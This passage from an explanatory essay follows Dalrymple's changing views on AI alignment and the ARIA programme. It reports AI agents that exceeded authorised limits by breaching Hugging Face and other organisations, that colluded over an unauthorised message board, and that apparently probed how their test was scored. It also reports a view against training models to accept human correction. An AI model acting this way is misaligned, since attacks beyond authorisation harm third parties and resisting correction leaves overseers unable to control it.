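Other doubts concern the theory behind Dalrymple's optimism. He believes that there are moral truths and has an unusual explanation of where they come from. He thinks that intelligent beings in different possible worlds, who can never communicate, could still reason about each other and settle on the same policy. Since no world can force anything on another, the policy would have to benefit everyone who follows it. For him, being good roughly means living as the largest such coalition would choose. A commenter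 on the dialogue with Vals called this a "promissory note" and asked for the missing details, including whether "the largest coalition" has a definite meaning and whether what it wants is compatible with human flourishing in the near future.

The practical claim doesn't depend on all of this theory, since a model could have learned decent human values from its training text even if there are no moral truths. His forecast depends more on the theory, which is his reason for expecting models to keep improving once they surpass their human teachers. That is the stage that worries Leike and Hubinger.

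### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to find out how the test was scored.

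Anthropic had similar problems. At the end of July, it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the three was Opus 4.7, which Dalrymple had already singled out as a step backwards. Another was Mythos 5. Anthropic covered it in the same safety report as Fable 5, the model Dalrymple praised.

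In Dalrymple's terms, the incidents are evidence that models don't reliably act on what they have learned. A person who understood what it is to be good would probably have stopped on realising that the target was somebody else's company. The incidents don't show that the agents were evil in the sense that emergent misalignment suggests, because the companies had asked them to hack something and the tests were partly at fault.

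Dalrymple had offered a possible explanation on the podcast, when the host asked why Claude behaved ruthlessly in simulated business competitions. During some of Claude's training, Anthropic tells it that it is in a test and that breaking the rules is useful there, to keep it from learning that it is a cheat by nature. Dalrymple suspected that Claude learned instead that tests are games in which nothing counts. He thought a good AI should treat simulations as real, since it can't be sure whether it is in one. His explanation might account for Claude's behaviour in tests that turned out to be connected to the real world, but it doesn't account for the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, because he believed that only Anthropic used the technique.

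The trend at OpenAI also counts against his argument that companies will correct their mistakes. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports results from the UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. In a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. That decision supports Dalrymple's view that companies have reasons to withhold misaligned products, but those reasons evidently didn't prevent OpenAI from training one.

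### A coalition of aligned AI systems

Dalrymple now expects some rogue AI and more aligned AI, and hopes that the aligned systems will form a coalition to defend people against the rogue ones. On The Cognitive Revolution, he said that much of the ARIA toolkit's work was now meant for the aligned systems, and that they could cooperate effectively only if they could prove things to each other.

Suppose one company's AI agents write a new operating system component, and a second company's agents must decide whether to install it. The second company's agents can't tell what the first company's agents intend, but they can agree on a specification, for example that the component never writes to another program's memory, and run the accompanying proof through a small checker. If the proof passes, they can use the component without trusting whoever wrote it.

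A rogue system could also supply a valid proof. The toolkit can show that software has a certain property, but not that its author is good, so it can't be used to decide who belongs in the coalition. This limits what proofs can do for Dalrymple's plan, but it also means the toolkit would still be useful if he turned out to be wrong about alignment, and the companies in the example would need it even more in that case.

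He also uses the coalition to answer the worry that a generally well-behaved model might betray its users once in a thousand times. If 20 AI systems work together and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of defecting on a given day, he said, a majority will never defect. With independent systems, the chance that at least 11 of the 20 defect on the same day is about

167,960 × (1/1,000)^11 ≈ 1.7 × 10^−28,

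where 167,960 is the number of ways to choose 11 systems out of 20. This is effectively zero.

The result depends almost entirely on the systems defecting independently. If a tenth of each system's defections come from a flaw that affects all 20 at once, a majority defects on 1 day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were far from independent, since more than half of them joined in. They all came from one company, though, and Dalrymple wants a coalition to include models from different developers, with instructions that reflect different cultures. He suggested a governing council with between 5 and 31 centres of power. This variety should help, but developers train their models on much of the same human writing and copy each other's methods, so the models would probably still share some flaws.

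He admitted that he had "a bit of a gap" in his account of how the coalition would start. He guessed that many people would experiment with platforms where agents meet and trade, until one platform paid well enough for businesses to stay. The agents would cover their costs by writing commercial software and would spend some of their time on public goods such as verified operating systems.

### The change of director

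Dalrymple announced his new line of work, "Alignment with Awakening", on 1 April 2026, according to the podcast's list of links. The name comes from his idea that developers should draw on the world's religious and philosophical traditions to train AI to be wise. His model is the bodhisattva, a Buddhist ideal of someone who is fully aware and devoted to helping others but refuses to be used for harm.

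ARIA wrote that Dalrymple had "decided to transition" to technical adviser, that Ammann had in effect been running the programme alongside him, and that the programme's core mission would stay the same. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), published on 30 April, put the handover in the context of its usual terms for programme directors. Directors typically serve for three years, with a possible two-year extension, and Dalrymple had served for almost three.

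So he would have had to decide about his future around this time anyway. An extension could have kept him in post until the programme ended in 2027, and his new interest is a plausible reason for not seeking one. He said on the podcast that much of his work outside ARIA over the previous year had been on system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's character. His views on alignment may therefore have influenced who ran the programme more than what it funded, though ARIA doesn't give them as a reason for his departure.

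### What his change of mind can explain

In ARIA's interview of November 2025, Dalrymple attributed the pivot to the speed of AI progress and did not mention alignment becoming easier. ARIA did not mention it either when it moved the applications to cybersecurity, nor did Ammann when she explained the changes in v2.0. New views on alignment may still have played a part. ARIA might have left them out because a public agency can cite METR's chart as evidence of rapid progress, but could hardly justify moving £18 million by citing its director's conversations with chatbots.

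The improvement in models' proof-writing can explain why Dalrymple cancelled the award without any change in his views on alignment, but a change in those views can't explain it alone. He would still have had his reason for cancelling if models had become good at writing proofs but no more trustworthy, because the machine-learning organisation would still have been duplicating skills that frontier models were about to acquire. If models had become more trustworthy but no better at proofs, the programme would still have needed someone to train them to write proofs.

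The dates are consistent with some influence. The two models that first impressed him came out before ARIA opened the second phase of the award on 25 June 2025, so he was already changing his mind when he invited full proposals, but he still went ahead with the competition. Claude Opus 4.5, the model central to his January claim, came out only in late November, after ARIA had cancelled the award.

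His new view had a clearer effect on the purpose of the work. In January 2026, while Dalrymple was still director, Vals asked him for his best ideas for reducing the remaining risk. He began with tools that Opus 4.5 could already use, which would eventually allow huge numbers of agents to build verified software and hardware together. "This is the direction I'm taking my ARIA programme," he said. He also argued that the world needed aligned AI quickly so that it could rewrite critical software in verified form before other AI attacked it. His optimism gave him another reason to pursue cybersecurity on a large scale, but it didn't start the move in that direction, because he had proposed the verified firewall two months earlier without any such argument.

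The change of goal owes most to Dalrymple's new view. The original plan required rivals to hold back their most powerful AI for years. By January, Dalrymple had told Alfour that he disagreed with the goal of coordinating a slowdown, so he was giving up a goal he no longer wanted in its old form. He also said on the podcast that alignment was going well enough to undermine an agreement to hold back, because each country now had less to fear from its own AI than from a rival that cheated. But Ammann wrote the new goal, and the reason she gave was that consensus had become less likely, not that it had become undesirable.

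Ammann's v2.0 also shows that the programme depends little on his optimism. She assumes that AI can greatly speed up formal methods "without needing to be blindly trusted", since a small checker can reject a bad proof whoever wrote it. She adds that how much AI can help people still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. A model that quietly does poor work, or drafts specifications with convenient gaps, would make the toolkit less useful even if every proof were valid. She therefore lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

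Dalrymple and Ammann also differ on how much control people should have over AI. Dalrymple now objects to training models to defer to human correction, because he thinks models are already better than the average person at judging what they should do. Ammann kept human steering and auditing of AI agents as one of the four parts of the tooling area.
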